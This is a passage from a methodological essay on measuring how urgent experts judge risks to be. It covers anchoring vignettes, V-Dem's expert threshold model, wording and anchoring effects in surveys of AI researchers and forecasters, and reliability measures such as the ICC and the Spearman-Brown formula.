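| F | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| G | 7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

F and G both rated the risk's urgency 7, but F thinks it is more urgent than both vignettes, while G thinks it is only as urgent as the mild one.

The method also works in the other direction, when different numbers hide the same judgement. The lenient and strict experts from the first section judged a risk alike, at x = 6, but gave it 8 and 4. Give them vignettes with underlying urgency of 2 and 8. The lenient expert, with f(x) = 5 + x/2, scores the vignettes 6 and 9, and the strict expert, with f(x) = 1 + x/2, scores them 2 and 5. Both put the risk between the vignettes, in category 3. If each expert's steps are equal, a formula from King and colleagues locates it exactly:

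(y − z_1) / (z_2 − z_1)

This gives (8 − 6)/(9 − 6) = 2/3 for the lenient expert and (4 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 2/3 for the strict one. The risk lies two thirds of the way from the mild vignette to the pressing one, just as 6 lies two thirds of the way from 2 to 8.

Tied ratings give less information. If F had given both vignettes a 7, the same rating as the risk, the risk's category could be anything from 2 to 4. King and colleagues also treat vignettes that a person puts in the wrong order as ties. The top of the scale can force a tie too, because an expert who gives the pressing vignette a 10 can't give a far more urgent risk anything higher.

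To get more out of imperfect answers, King and colleagues also built a statistical model that allows for chance errors and estimates how far people's standards differ. Without the vignettes, and allowing for age, sex and education, the Chinese respondents seemed to have 0.67 standard deviations more political say than the Mexicans, but with the vignettes they had 0.36 less. The result reversed because the Chinese respondents set a much lower bar for moving from "no say at all" to "little say".

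No instrument can measure how much say people have in politics, so in this example the only check is general knowledge of the two countries. Eyesight can be tested directly. King and colleagues asked people in Slovakia and China how much difficulty they had recognising someone across a road, and gave half of them an eye chart test. The Chinese respondents did considerably worse on the chart. An ordinary analysis of the self-ratings showed no difference between the countries, but the analysis with vignettes showed worse sight in China, as the chart did.

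### Where the method fails

The correction depends on two assumptions. King and colleagues call the first response consistency, which means that people use the scale in the same way for themselves and for the vignettes. The second is vignette equivalence, which means that everyone understands each vignette in the same way, apart from random variation. Vignette equivalence can fail in ways researchers may not expect. When King and colleagues were developing health questions, they considered describing a person who could run 20 kilometres. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa took a wish to run such a distance as a sign of oddness or even mental illness, and so judged this person less healthy than someone who could run only five.

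In *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* (2013), Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues tested both assumptions with people aged 50 and over at eight sites in Africa and Asia. For vignette equivalence, they checked whether the perceived distance between vignettes changed with age, sex, education or country. For response consistency, they compared the cut-off points people used for the vignettes with those that fitted objective tests, such as walking speed and word recall, which they had at only three sites and for a few hundred people. Both assumptions failed between countries. Within countries, vignette equivalence held at most of the African sites and in India, but not at the other Asian sites.

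At nearly every site, the average scores put the vignettes in the intended order, so a researcher who checked only the order would have seen almost nothing wrong. A correct order is therefore weak evidence that people understood the vignettes alike. The problem also arises within a single country. In *Slipping Anchor?*, Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and O'Donnell (2011) rejected both assumptions for older people in England who reported on their physical and mental functioning, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning.

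These failures are a reason to treat corrected scores as estimates, but hardly a reason to prefer raw scores, because comparing raw scores assumes that people use the scale the same way.

Experts may also break response consistency, the assumption that people score real and invented cases by the same standard. Someone who has spent ten years on a risk may want a minister to act on it and so push its score up, with no reason to do the same for an invented case. Vignettes can correct for a habit of scoring generously, but they would leave this exaggeration in and even make it look like a real difference in judgement.

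### Thousands of experts with their own thresholds

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) deals with differences in how more than 4,000 country experts use rating scales. They rate aspects of democracy that nobody can observe directly, typically with five experts for each country and year. One question covers freedom from political killings, rated from 0 to 4 with a written description for each number. A 2 means that such killings happen "occasionally", and a 3 means that they happen in "a few isolated cases". These labels help, but each expert still has to decide how many cases count as "a few".

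In *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (2026), Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues explain how the project turns the scores into estimates. They assume that each country has a true level z in a given year and that each expert perceives it with some error. The expert then compares this perception with a personal set of thresholds, the points where a 2 becomes a 3 and a 3 becomes a 4. If τ_k is the expert's upper threshold for score k, σ is the typical size of the expert's errors, and F is the normal curve's running total, then:

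Pr(score = k) = F((τ_k − z)/σ) − F((τ_{k−1} − z)/σ)

Suppose the true level is 0.5 and both experts have σ = 0.5. A lenient expert whose 3 covers the range from 0 to 1 will answer 3 about 68% of the time. A strict expert whose 3 covers the range from 1 to 2 will answer 2 or less about 84% of the time. Once the analyst knows these thresholds, a 3 from the lenient expert and a 2 from the strict one are consistent, while two 3s would suggest disagreement. An erratic expert with the lenient thresholds but σ = 2 would answer 3 only about 20% of the time, and the calculation gives such an expert less weight.

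A plain average can't make any of these distinctions. In *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, Marquardt and Pemstein (2018) point out that averaging is still the standard practice and may be inaccurate when experts differ in knowledge and in how they read the scale.

To estimate thresholds, analysts need experts who have rated the same cases. Experts on the same country rate the same century or so of its history, which is enough to compare them. Comparing an expert on Norway with one on Peru is much harder, because most experts rate only one country. V-Dem therefore recruits some people to rate a second country over a long period and others to rate several more countries for a single year. Since 2016 it has also given experts vignettes, which describe imaginary countries without names or dates, so that everyone can rate them. Its staff replace vignettes that experts rank inconsistently,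 and replaced about a fifth of the set in 2018.

The method works less well when experts' ratings overlap little. Pemstein and colleagues found that a standard version of their model pulled some northern European countries towards the middle of the scale, even where the experts had given them perfect scores. They instead start from the experts' average, weighted by how confident each expert felt, and move away from it only where the data show differences in how experts use the scale. They acknowledge that when experts barely overlap, such differences go uncorrected, which leaves the model's estimates close to the average.

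V-Dem's experts can give a run of years the same score by clicking and dragging the mouse. If the model treated forty identical scores as forty separate judgements, the experts would look far more reliable than they are. Pemstein and colleagues therefore count any period in which no expert changes a score as a single observation.

Twenty interviews that each end with one urgency rating supply only twenty numbers. A model that gives each expert nine thresholds on the ten-point scale and one error size has 201 unknowns, including the urgency of the risk. Even a crude model, in which experts share one view of the risk and differ only by a fixed amount of generosity, has 21. An 8 could come from an urgent risk or a generous expert, and no statistical method can separate the two. Converting the ratings to ranks wouldn't help, because each expert has rated only one risk. If each expert also rated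 the same two vignettes, there would be sixty numbers. The crude model could then allow each expert a separate view of the risk and still have only 42 unknowns.

V-Dem's approach has a drawback for questions about urgency. Pemstein and colleagues look for one true level per country and year, so they treat disagreement between experts as a difference in scale use or as error. That is reasonable for political killings, which either happened or didn't. But experts on a new technology may disagree in good faith about the future, and this kind of model could remove disagreement that a policymaker needs to hear about. The simpler correction by King and colleagues keeps each person's judgement separate, so it suits a small set of interviews better.

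### Vignettes for an urgency question

A good urgency vignette should vary the cost of waiting and keep everything else the same. Here are three, with invented towns:

- **Tarrow.** A sea wall protects 2,000 homes. Engineers expect it to fail in about fifteen years. A new wall takes four years to build.
- **Melby.** A sea wall protects 2,000 homes. Engineers expect it to fail in about five years. A new wall takes four years to build.
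- **Corran.** A sea wall protects 2,000 homes. Engineers expect it to fail in about four years. A new wall takes four years to build.

The interviewer asks the same question about each town and about the real risk: "From 1 to 10, how urgent is it to start work now, rather than in two years?" After a two-year wait, Tarrow would still finish its wall nine years early, but Melby would spend a year without protection and Corran two years. The ratio of reaction time to time left, which Lenton and colleagues use, puts the towns in the same order, with about 0.27 for Tarrow, 0.8 for Melby and 1 for Corran.

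All three towns have the same number of homes at stake, so the answers also show what an expert means by "urgent". Someone who gives all three towns a 4 is probably rating the stakes rather than the timing, and the interviewer can ask about that right away.

It is less clear whether sea walls are the right subject. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* cites evidence that general health vignettes break the two assumptions less often than vignettes about particular diseases. That favours cases outside the experts' own field, where they have no professional disputes. But experts on catastrophic risks may keep their high numbers for catastrophes and give every sea wall a 2 or less. They would then all rate the real risk above all three towns, and the vignettes would not distinguish one expert from another. King and colleagues found that the first two or three vignettes provide much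 of the benefit if they are close to the answers people give about themselves. An interviewer who finds in a pilot that experts rate every risk above Corran should keep the schedules but make the consequences worse, perhaps by putting a city of a million people behind the wall.

Vignettes take up interview time, and *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) lists the extra burden among the method's main problems. Asking only which town the risk most resembles would save time, but King and colleagues tried a similar shortcut and found that it did worse, partly because people struggled to keep all the vignettes in mind at once. They recommend asking for the real rating first and then going through the vignettes in random order. An expert who has just given Corran a 9 might otherwise choose the next number with that 9 in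 mind.

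## How far do wording and earlier numbers move a rating?

Vignettes help with differences between experts. But in most interview studies every expert hears the same question, which can push all the answers in the same direction. Framing is a change in the answer caused by asking the same thing in different words or formats. Anchoring is the pull of an earlier number on a later numerical judgement, such as the effect of Corran's 9 on the next score. Neither shows up as disagreement between experts. If a leading question adds two points to every rating, twenty experts will agree about as well as before, but their average will be two points too high.

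### What the numbers on the scale suggest

Schwarz, Knäuper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, asked German adults to rate how successful they had been in life on an eleven-step scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". Some people saw the steps numbered from 0 to 10, and others from −5 to +5. In the first group, 34% chose a number from 0 to 5, but only 13% of the second group chose one of the matching steps, from −5 to 0. The researchers attributed this to people taking 0 to mean an absence of success and −5 to mean outright failure, which far fewer wanted to report.

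An expert who rates urgency has to guess what a 1 means. It could mean that waiting does no harm, or that acting now would be a mistake. Some experts lean towards thinking that early action is a mistake, like the interviewee of Field and colleagues who objected to early red lines. That person might choose −2 on a scale from −5 to +5 but 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, and a reader would take the 3 for mild urgency. The midpoint of the 1-to-10 scale is also 5.5, so an expert who picks 5 to mean "middling" gives a rating in the lower half. Nobody seems to have measured how much either problem affects urgency ratings, but an interviewer can avoid both by saying what 1, 5 and 10 stand for.

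### Every task, or every occupation

The best-known wording effect in surveys of AI experts concerns dates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. They asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 when the same would be true of every occupation. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what society would adopt. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance for all tasks by 2047, and for all occupations by 2116.

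An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. But for a government that needs twenty years to prepare, the ratio of reaction time to time left is 20/24, or about 0.83, on the first forecast and 20/93, or about 0.22, on the second.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they list several possibilities. People who got the occupations question had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case may have led them to give a later final date. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have imagined adoption despite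 being told not to. If so, part of the gap is a difference in meaning, and only the rest is framing in the strict sense. A gap of more than sixty years also appeared in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't a fluke.

A second effect in the same survey is cleaner, because the two versions of the question are logically equivalent. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half estimated the probability at fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away when respondents gave years and 34 years away when they gave probabilities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, had already found framing effects in all its prediction questions and in its pilots. It averaged the two versions, and later surveys have done the same. This is a reasonable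 compromise, but nobody knows which version is closer to what respondents believe, so the average is uncertain too.

Even when the wording of a question stays the same from year to year, it can affect whether answers seem to have changed. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier, so both wordings support the conclusion that researchers had come to expect faster progress. The wordings disagreed in an earlier comparison. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers 49 people who answered in both 2016 and 2019, and whose combined date for machines that outperform humans at everything seemed to slip from 2062 to 2076. When the team tested the two versions of the question separately, the shift was statistically significant with fixed years (p = 0.03) but far from significant with fixed probabilities (p = 0.86).

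The forecast dates are now outdated, because they are three years old and AI has advanced quickly since. The wording effect is still relevant, though. In the journal version of the paper, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues still had no explanation for the gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations.

### Percentages, odds and lightning

The 2023 survey also put three versions of a question about human extinction, "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", to different random groups.

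| Wording of the cause | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet the group that read about loss of control gave higher answers, as had also happened in 2022, perhaps because a named mechanism is easier to imagine. The time limit made very little difference. Respondents may have thought that nearly all the danger falls within this century, or they may have paid little attention to the period. An interviewer who adds "within five years" to an urgency question shouldn't assume that respondents will take it into account.

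*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a much larger difference among the public. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and the median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the researchers first gave ten examples of probabilities, including the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. They then asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

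The follow-up changed both the format and the examples. People may tend to give whole numbers between 1 and 99 when asked for percentages, while odds may remind them of lotteries. The examples may also have anchored the answers, since the new median for extinction is close to the figure in the newborn president example. Separating the two effects would require four groups, with percentages and odds each tested with and without the examples.

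In *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the AI Impacts surveys, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that experts who answer "5%" mean a tiny chance. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if those were clumsy attempts at tiny numbers too. Compared with other respondents, those who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher answers, although they had probably come across other rare events to compare the risk with. This last argument is the weakest, since people who worry about a subject have more reason to think about it.

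As of October 2025, Grace knew of only one observation of the effect, among members of the public. In a comment on the institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee wrote, in a personal capacity, that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts, who mostly had settled views already. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller than 750,000-fold could change any policy that relied on the number. Odds aren't obviously the better format either, because "1 in 15 million" might be the distorted answer.

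### A vote share that became a probability

In 2025 the same institute had a different problem with wording, this time in the write-up. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys experts about the future of AI. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 at length, then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the report described as the chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

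These are different quantities, as the blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows with an example. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert is 90% sure that the panel will call it rapid. If it doesn't, there is still a 20% chance that the panel will call it rapid by mistake. The expert's probability that the panel announces rapid progress is then

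0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

which is much higher than the 23% the expert believes in. Even this is the chance of a collective verdict, whereas the question was about a share of votes. One expert may feel certain that 30% of panellists will vote "rapid" and another may have only a faint hunch of it, but both should answer 30.

The respondents probably confused the questions too. The text ran to three and a half pages, nearly all of it descriptions of the scenarios, and did not repeat the question at the end. One respondent, an experienced forecaster, admitted answering the wrong question. The 23% is therefore hard to correct, because it may mix vote shares from some respondents with probabilities from others.

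After the user Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem and titotal took it up, the institute corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to say "rapid". The researchers defended their design by arguing that nobody can score a forecast about "rapid progress" without some way of deciding what happened, and that a later panel vote provides one. Ezra Karger of the institute added that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, which titotal accepted. The suggested fix is to ask for the probability directly and then ask separately about the panel's vote, so that readers see the experts' opinions and researchers still have a forecast they can score.

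Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario described so much progress that it raised everyone's sense of what was normal. The complaint was wrong as a forecast, because AI in mathematics and software has already overtaken that scenario, but its point about wording still holds. People use the options offered to judge what a reasonable answer is, and an expert who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario had no way to say so.

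### Where catastrophe begins

Written descriptions for the points on a scale reduce this guesswork, but someone has to decide where each one begins. In the Delphi study of AI risks, Saeri and colleagues first counted financial losses as catastrophic from 10 billion dollars. When they tested the scale on six experts, who thought aloud while using it, that figure proved too low because some of the risks were already causing larger losses in a year. An expert applying the original description literally would have had to put nearly all of their 100 points on "catastrophic" for such a risk, whatever they thought of its future. The team raised the threshold to 100 billion dollars but left the level below, "severe", ending at 10 billion, so a loss of 50 billion now fits neither level.

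The level also covers deaths, damage to democracy and other harms, which may not be equally severe. Saeri and colleagues suspect that a permanent authoritarian takeover, which the scale treats as equivalent to a million deaths, might be equivalent to a hundred million. Two experts can therefore each put 15 points on "catastrophic" for the same risk while one is thinking of money and the other of the end of free elections.

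The researchers emphasized a 10% threshold for the chance of catastrophe. Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance if companies and governments carried on as they were, and five stayed above 10% even with pragmatic efforts. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in the descriptions could move individual risks across the threshold. Of the five risks, three were at 12% and two at 11%, so a slightly stricter description of catastrophe might have left none above 10%, and a slightly looser one might have added misaligned AI, at 9%. The claim that "five risks remain intolerable" therefore depends partly on the risks and partly on how the top level was described. The finding that all 24 risks became less severe with mitigation is much less sensitive to wording, since the experts used the same descriptions for both scenarios.

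### The pull of an earlier number

Anchoring can shift answers even when the wording of the question stays the same. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of people and asking whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. They then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw a 10 and 45% for those who saw a 65.

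Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, express the size of such a pull as an anchoring index:

(median after high number − median after low number) / (high number − low number)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the earlier number had no influence, and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the number did.

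Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number they have seen and adjust too little. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed that people who ask themselves whether a number is right call up evidence that fits it. An expert who considers whether a risk could be a 9 thinks of reasons why it might be. If so, anchoring interferes with the retrieval step that Tourangeau and Rasinski described and changes the judgement, the x in the formula for a score. Frederick and Mochon (2012), in *A Scale Distortion Theory of Anchoring*, argue that an earlier number often changes only how people use the scale, which is f. An interviewer could check which has changed by asking a second question in other units, such as the year by which work has to begin. If hearing a 9 raises the rating but doesn't change the year, the expert's view of the risk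 hasn't changed.

Anchoring has replicated well, unlike many famous effects in psychology. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 findings with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. All four of their anchoring questions, one of them about the height of Mount Everest, produced large effects. They also reproduced a finding related to the Schwarz result: people report watching more television when the answer options cover longer hours. However, Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, found little sign that a number in the surroundings, such as one in a restaurant's name, affects what people expect to pay. Anchoring seems to depend on a person considering the number as a possible answer.

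Expertise doesn't remove the effect of earlier numbers. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) gave German legal professionals the file of a fictional shoplifting case. The participants threw a pair of dice, loaded to total 3 or 9, and said whether the sentence should be longer or shorter than that number of months. Although they knew the dice were irrelevant to the case, those who threw a 9 then proposed just under eight months on average, and those who threw a 3 just over five. This gives an anchoring index (the difference between the average answers divided by the difference between the dice totals) of a little over 0.4. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) let estate agents inspect a real house and varied only the listing price they were given. The agents' valuations followed the listing price, although they mostly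 denied taking it into account. This is weaker evidence of bias, since a listing price usually carries some information about a house.

Both studies asked professionals about an unfamiliar case, whereas the experts in an urgency interview usually know their risk very well. An earlier number may barely affect the ratings of those who arrive with a settled view, but it can have more influence the more an expert has to improvise.

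### In the interview

None of these experiments used urgency ratings, so their implications for interviews are inferences, some better supported than others.

The inference is strongest for an example number. Interviewers often explain a scale by using it: "So if you thought it was very pressing, you might say 8." The expert then has an 8 to consider, much like the judges with their dice. If the index were 0.4, an interviewer who used 8 as the example would get ratings two points higher than one who used 3, because 0.4 × (8 − 3) = 2. That shift is larger than the one-point gap that four of the five experts in the invented panel put between risks X and Y. The true effect on someone with firm views is probably smaller, but it is easy to avoid, because the interviewer can describe the ends of the scale without giving an example number. Saeri and colleagues took the same precaution when they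 described their scenario of pragmatic efforts, leaving out details such as a percentage of national income for fear that experts would anchor on them.

There is also good evidence that question order affects answers, though it comes from other kinds of question. The public's answers on the Monetary Control Bill shifted after a block of questions on inflation, and the AI Impacts respondents gave their very late date after thinking about particular occupations. An urgency rating at the end of an interview follows an hour of questions on one subject, a much longer lead-in than in either survey. By then, an expert who has been explaining how a risk could go wrong has the frightening details fresh in mind. When the expert rates several risks, each score can also influence the next. Someone who starts by giving nuclear war a 10 may rate the next risk lower by comparison, or may stay near the top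 of the scale out of momentum. Because these effects push the later score in opposite directions, nobody can correct for them by guessing.

A colleague's rating, unlike a dice roll, is evidence, so an expert who hears that a respected researcher said 9 might reasonably raise their own rating a little. A Delphi study uses this effect on purpose, with two safeguards. Saeri and colleagues collected everyone's first ratings before showing them histograms of the panel's answers and the reasons behind them, and they kept the ratings anonymous so that panelists couldn't link them to famous names. An interviewer who mentions that "most people we've talked to say 8 or 9" provides neither safeguard. The remark also makes later ratings depend partly on earlier ones, so twenty ratings gathered this way contain less information than twenty independent ones.

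Most of the evidence on respondents' wish to please comes from other subjects. Tourangeau and Smith (1996) found in *Asking Sensitive Questions* that people admit to more drug use and more sexual partners in private than to an interviewer. How soon a minister should act on AI is a less sensitive question, but an expert can usually tell what the interviewer's organisation hopes to hear. Asking "How urgent is this?" also implies that the problem is at least somewhat urgent. Grace and colleagues tried to keep such cues out of their survey by mentioning only the future of AI progress in the invitation, not risk. In 2022 Grace also varied the logos and affiliations on the invitations and saw no systematic effect on how many people replied, but this doesn't show whether those who replied changed their answers to please the sender.

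The LEAP question has one advantage here because it asks what other experts will say, which is an established way to get around people's reluctance to state an unpopular view as their own. An interviewer could ask "What would most of your colleagues say?" after the main rating and follow up if the two answers differ widely.

### What careful design can repair

Better wording can remove misunderstandings. Defining urgency, specifying a period and describing several points on the scale would stop one expert from rating stakes while another rates timing. But these changes can't settle which of two sensible wordings is right. Asking how likely an event is by fixed years and asking by what year it will reach fixed probabilities are both clear questions, yet they produced estimates of 34 and 17 years for the same event. Publishing both estimates would be more honest than choosing one.

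Pilot testing catches wording that strikes people as odd, and six people thinking aloud were enough to reveal the problem with the 10-billion-dollar threshold. It is much worse at catching framing effects, because each tester sees only one version and finds it natural. The AI Impacts team also had people think aloud through its questions, but the gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations remained.

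Asking about risks in random order protects comparisons between them. Suppose that whichever of three risks comes first gets one extra point. With a fixed order, the first risk gains a whole point on the others. With random order, each risk comes first in about a third of the interviews, so every average rises by about a third of a point and the ranking stays the same. Three risks can come in six orders, so with 18 interviews a researcher can use each order exactly three times instead of leaving the balance to chance. But the averages are still a third of a point too high, and any single expert's scores are as distorted as before. Random order also doesn't remove influences present in every interview, such as the interviewer's employer or the hour of talk before the rating.

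To measure how much the hour of talk moves ratings, an interviewer could ask half of the experts for the rating at the start and half at the end. If ratings have a standard deviation of about two points across experts, then with twenty interviews the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of 2 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.9. The talk would have to move ratings by nearly two points before the interviewer could tell the effect from chance.

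Unlike an online form, an interviewer can ask an expert about inconsistent answers. If an expert rates a risk 9 and then says that work could start in five years without much loss, the interviewer can read both answers back and ask for an explanation. The expert may lower the rating, bring the date forward, or say that "urgent" meant something else to them.

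## How reliable is one expert's rating, and how many experts are enough?

Experts who hear the same well-worded question still give different numbers, and one expert may give a different number next week. Researchers measure how much these differences matter with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of all the variation in a set of scores that comes from differences between the things people are rating:

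ICC = variance between risks / (variance between risks + variance from other sources)

If the experts agree on every risk's score, the scores vary only between risks, and the ICC is 1. If the ICC is near 0, knowing which risk an expert is scoring barely helps predict the score.

### Agreement on level and agreement on order

The answer depends on whether a difference in generosity counts as disagreement. Experts A, B, C and E in the invented panel rank the three risks identically but use different parts of the scale. The usual calculation splits the variation in their twelve scores into 1.56 from the risks, 4.00 from the experts' different average scores, and 0.11 left over. Their agreement on level, meaning the actual numbers, is then

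1.56 / (1.56 + 4.00 + 0.11) = 0.27

and their agreement on order, which ignores how generous each expert is, is

1.56 / (1.56 + 0.11) = 0.93

A minister who wants to know which risk to tackle first needs agreement on order. An official with a rule such as "fund everything rated 8 or above" needs agreement on level, and so does anyone comparing risks that different experts scored. Adding expert D, who gave Y a 1 when the others put it first, cuts the two figures to 0.11 and 0.18. (Three risks are far too few for a trustworthy ICC, but the arithmetic is the same with thirty.)

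The ICC also depends on which risks the experts rate. Suppose each expert's error has a variance of 1. If the risks differ widely, with a variance of 4, the ICC is 4/5, or 0.8. If the interviewer asks only about frightening risks, with a variance of 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.2, even though the experts' error is the same. If twenty experts all rate a single risk, the ICC can't be calculated because there is no variation between risks, and the interviewer can report only how widely the answers spread.

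### Level, pattern and occasion

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variability in judgement, and divide it into level, pattern and occasion noise. Level noise is the difference between generous and severe raters, such as A and C. Pattern noise is a particular rater's different response to particular cases, as when a security specialist rates cyberattacks higher than other experts do but rates everything else as they do. Occasion noise is the difference between one person's answers to the same question on different days.

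Vignettes can correct level noise, which doesn't harm a ranking anyway if every expert rates every item. Vignettes can't correct pattern noise, which can distort a ranking even when every expert rates every item. To measure occasion noise, the interviewer has to ask the same expert again later.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, applied this division to 134,991 reviews of research proposals at four Norwegian funders, all scored from 1 to 7. They measured how far each score lay from the average for its proposal. Stable habits of individual reviewers explained 3.1% of the variation in these distances. The proposals themselves explained 24.1%, so some proposals consistently divided their reviewers more than others did. Another 55.2% was unexplained and presumably mixes pattern and occasion noise.

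If urgency ratings behave the same way, correcting for each expert's generosity would remove only a little of the disagreement, but they may not. Some of the reviewers had scored more than a hundred proposals against fixed criteria, which probably made their standards more alike, whereas an expert who gives one rating at the end of an interview has had no such practice.

Choosing more specialised experts doesn't seem to help either. Hesselberg and colleagues expected reviewers picked for their knowledge of the subject to agree with each other more than ordinary panel members did, but the specialists agreed slightly less. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, expertise made no difference to how often two reviewers agreed that a proposal should be funded.

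### What happens when several experts rate the same thing

Research funding and conference reviewing provide some of the best evidence, because the raters are specialists and the scores have consequences. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, reproduced the review process of the US National Institutes of Health with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The reviewers agreed neither in their scores nor in their written criticisms, and an application's outcome depended more on who read it than on what it proposed. One of the team told the University of Wisconsin (Hamilton, 2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*) that each reviewer consistently gave worse scores when they listed more weaknesses. But reviewers used the scale differently, varying in how many weaknesses it took to lose a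 point.

The 25 applications were also similar in quality, since the institutes eventually funded all of them. Reviewers would surely have agreed more if the set had included some very weak ones. But ministers face a similar problem when they choose among risks that are all serious.

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 both committees reviewed the same 166 papers, and only about half of the papers that one accepted were also accepted by the other, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Random choices would have given an overlap of 23.5%. In the 2021 repeat, the committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, compared with about 35% for random choices at the same acceptance rate, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). If each committee accepted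 22.7% of papers, roughly 11.2% were accepted by both and 11.5% by that committee alone, so the overlap was again about half. Each decision came from a whole committee, after several people had read the paper.

The closest study to an expert interview is *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, January 2026). Three psychiatrists rated 360 answers that AI models gave to invented users in distress. They first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and comparing practice ratings. They then independently scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight aspects, with a written description for every score. The ICC for a single psychiatrist was 0.269 overall and ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the aspects. Researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor.

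Interviews afterwards explained much of the gap. The most lenient psychiatrist first asked "could this hurt someone?" and was content with answers that did no harm. Another cared most about whether the person would seek help, and marked down answers that were safe but cold. The strictest wanted answers to consider the user's culture, and gave high marks for "boundaries" only if the AI had reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, so this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries. The most lenient only required answers to suggest professional help and not pose as therapy, and gave scores from 3 to 5.

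Jafari and colleagues conclude that this is a conflict of values that better measurement can't remove. That seems half right. One more sentence in the instructions, saying whether a good answer must include the reminder, would have brought the boundaries scores much closer together, but it would not have settled whether an AI ought to give the reminder. Similarly, defining "urgent" could bring experts' ratings closer together without settling their disagreements over values.

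The psychiatrists also rated the severity and likelihood of the potential harm separately, and the two scores correlated at 0.91. They seem to have formed one overall impression of danger and reported it twice. So asking an expert for severity, probability and urgency separately, which the first section recommended, doesn't guarantee three separate judgements.

### The Spearman-Brown formula

Averaging several experts helps because their errors partly cancel. Let V be the variance between risks and E the variance of one expert's error. The average of k experts has an error variance of only E/k, so its reliability is V / (V + E/k). If r = V / (V + E) is the reliability of one expert, this becomes the Spearman-Brown formula:

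reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one expert's rating has a reliability of r = 0.2, the average of five experts' ratings has a reliability of (5 × 0.2) / (1 + 4 × 0.2) = 1/1.8, or 0.56. With sixteen experts, it rises to 3.2/4 = 0.80.

| Reliability of one expert | Average of 5 | Average of 10 | Average of 20 | Experts needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 36 |
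| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 4 |

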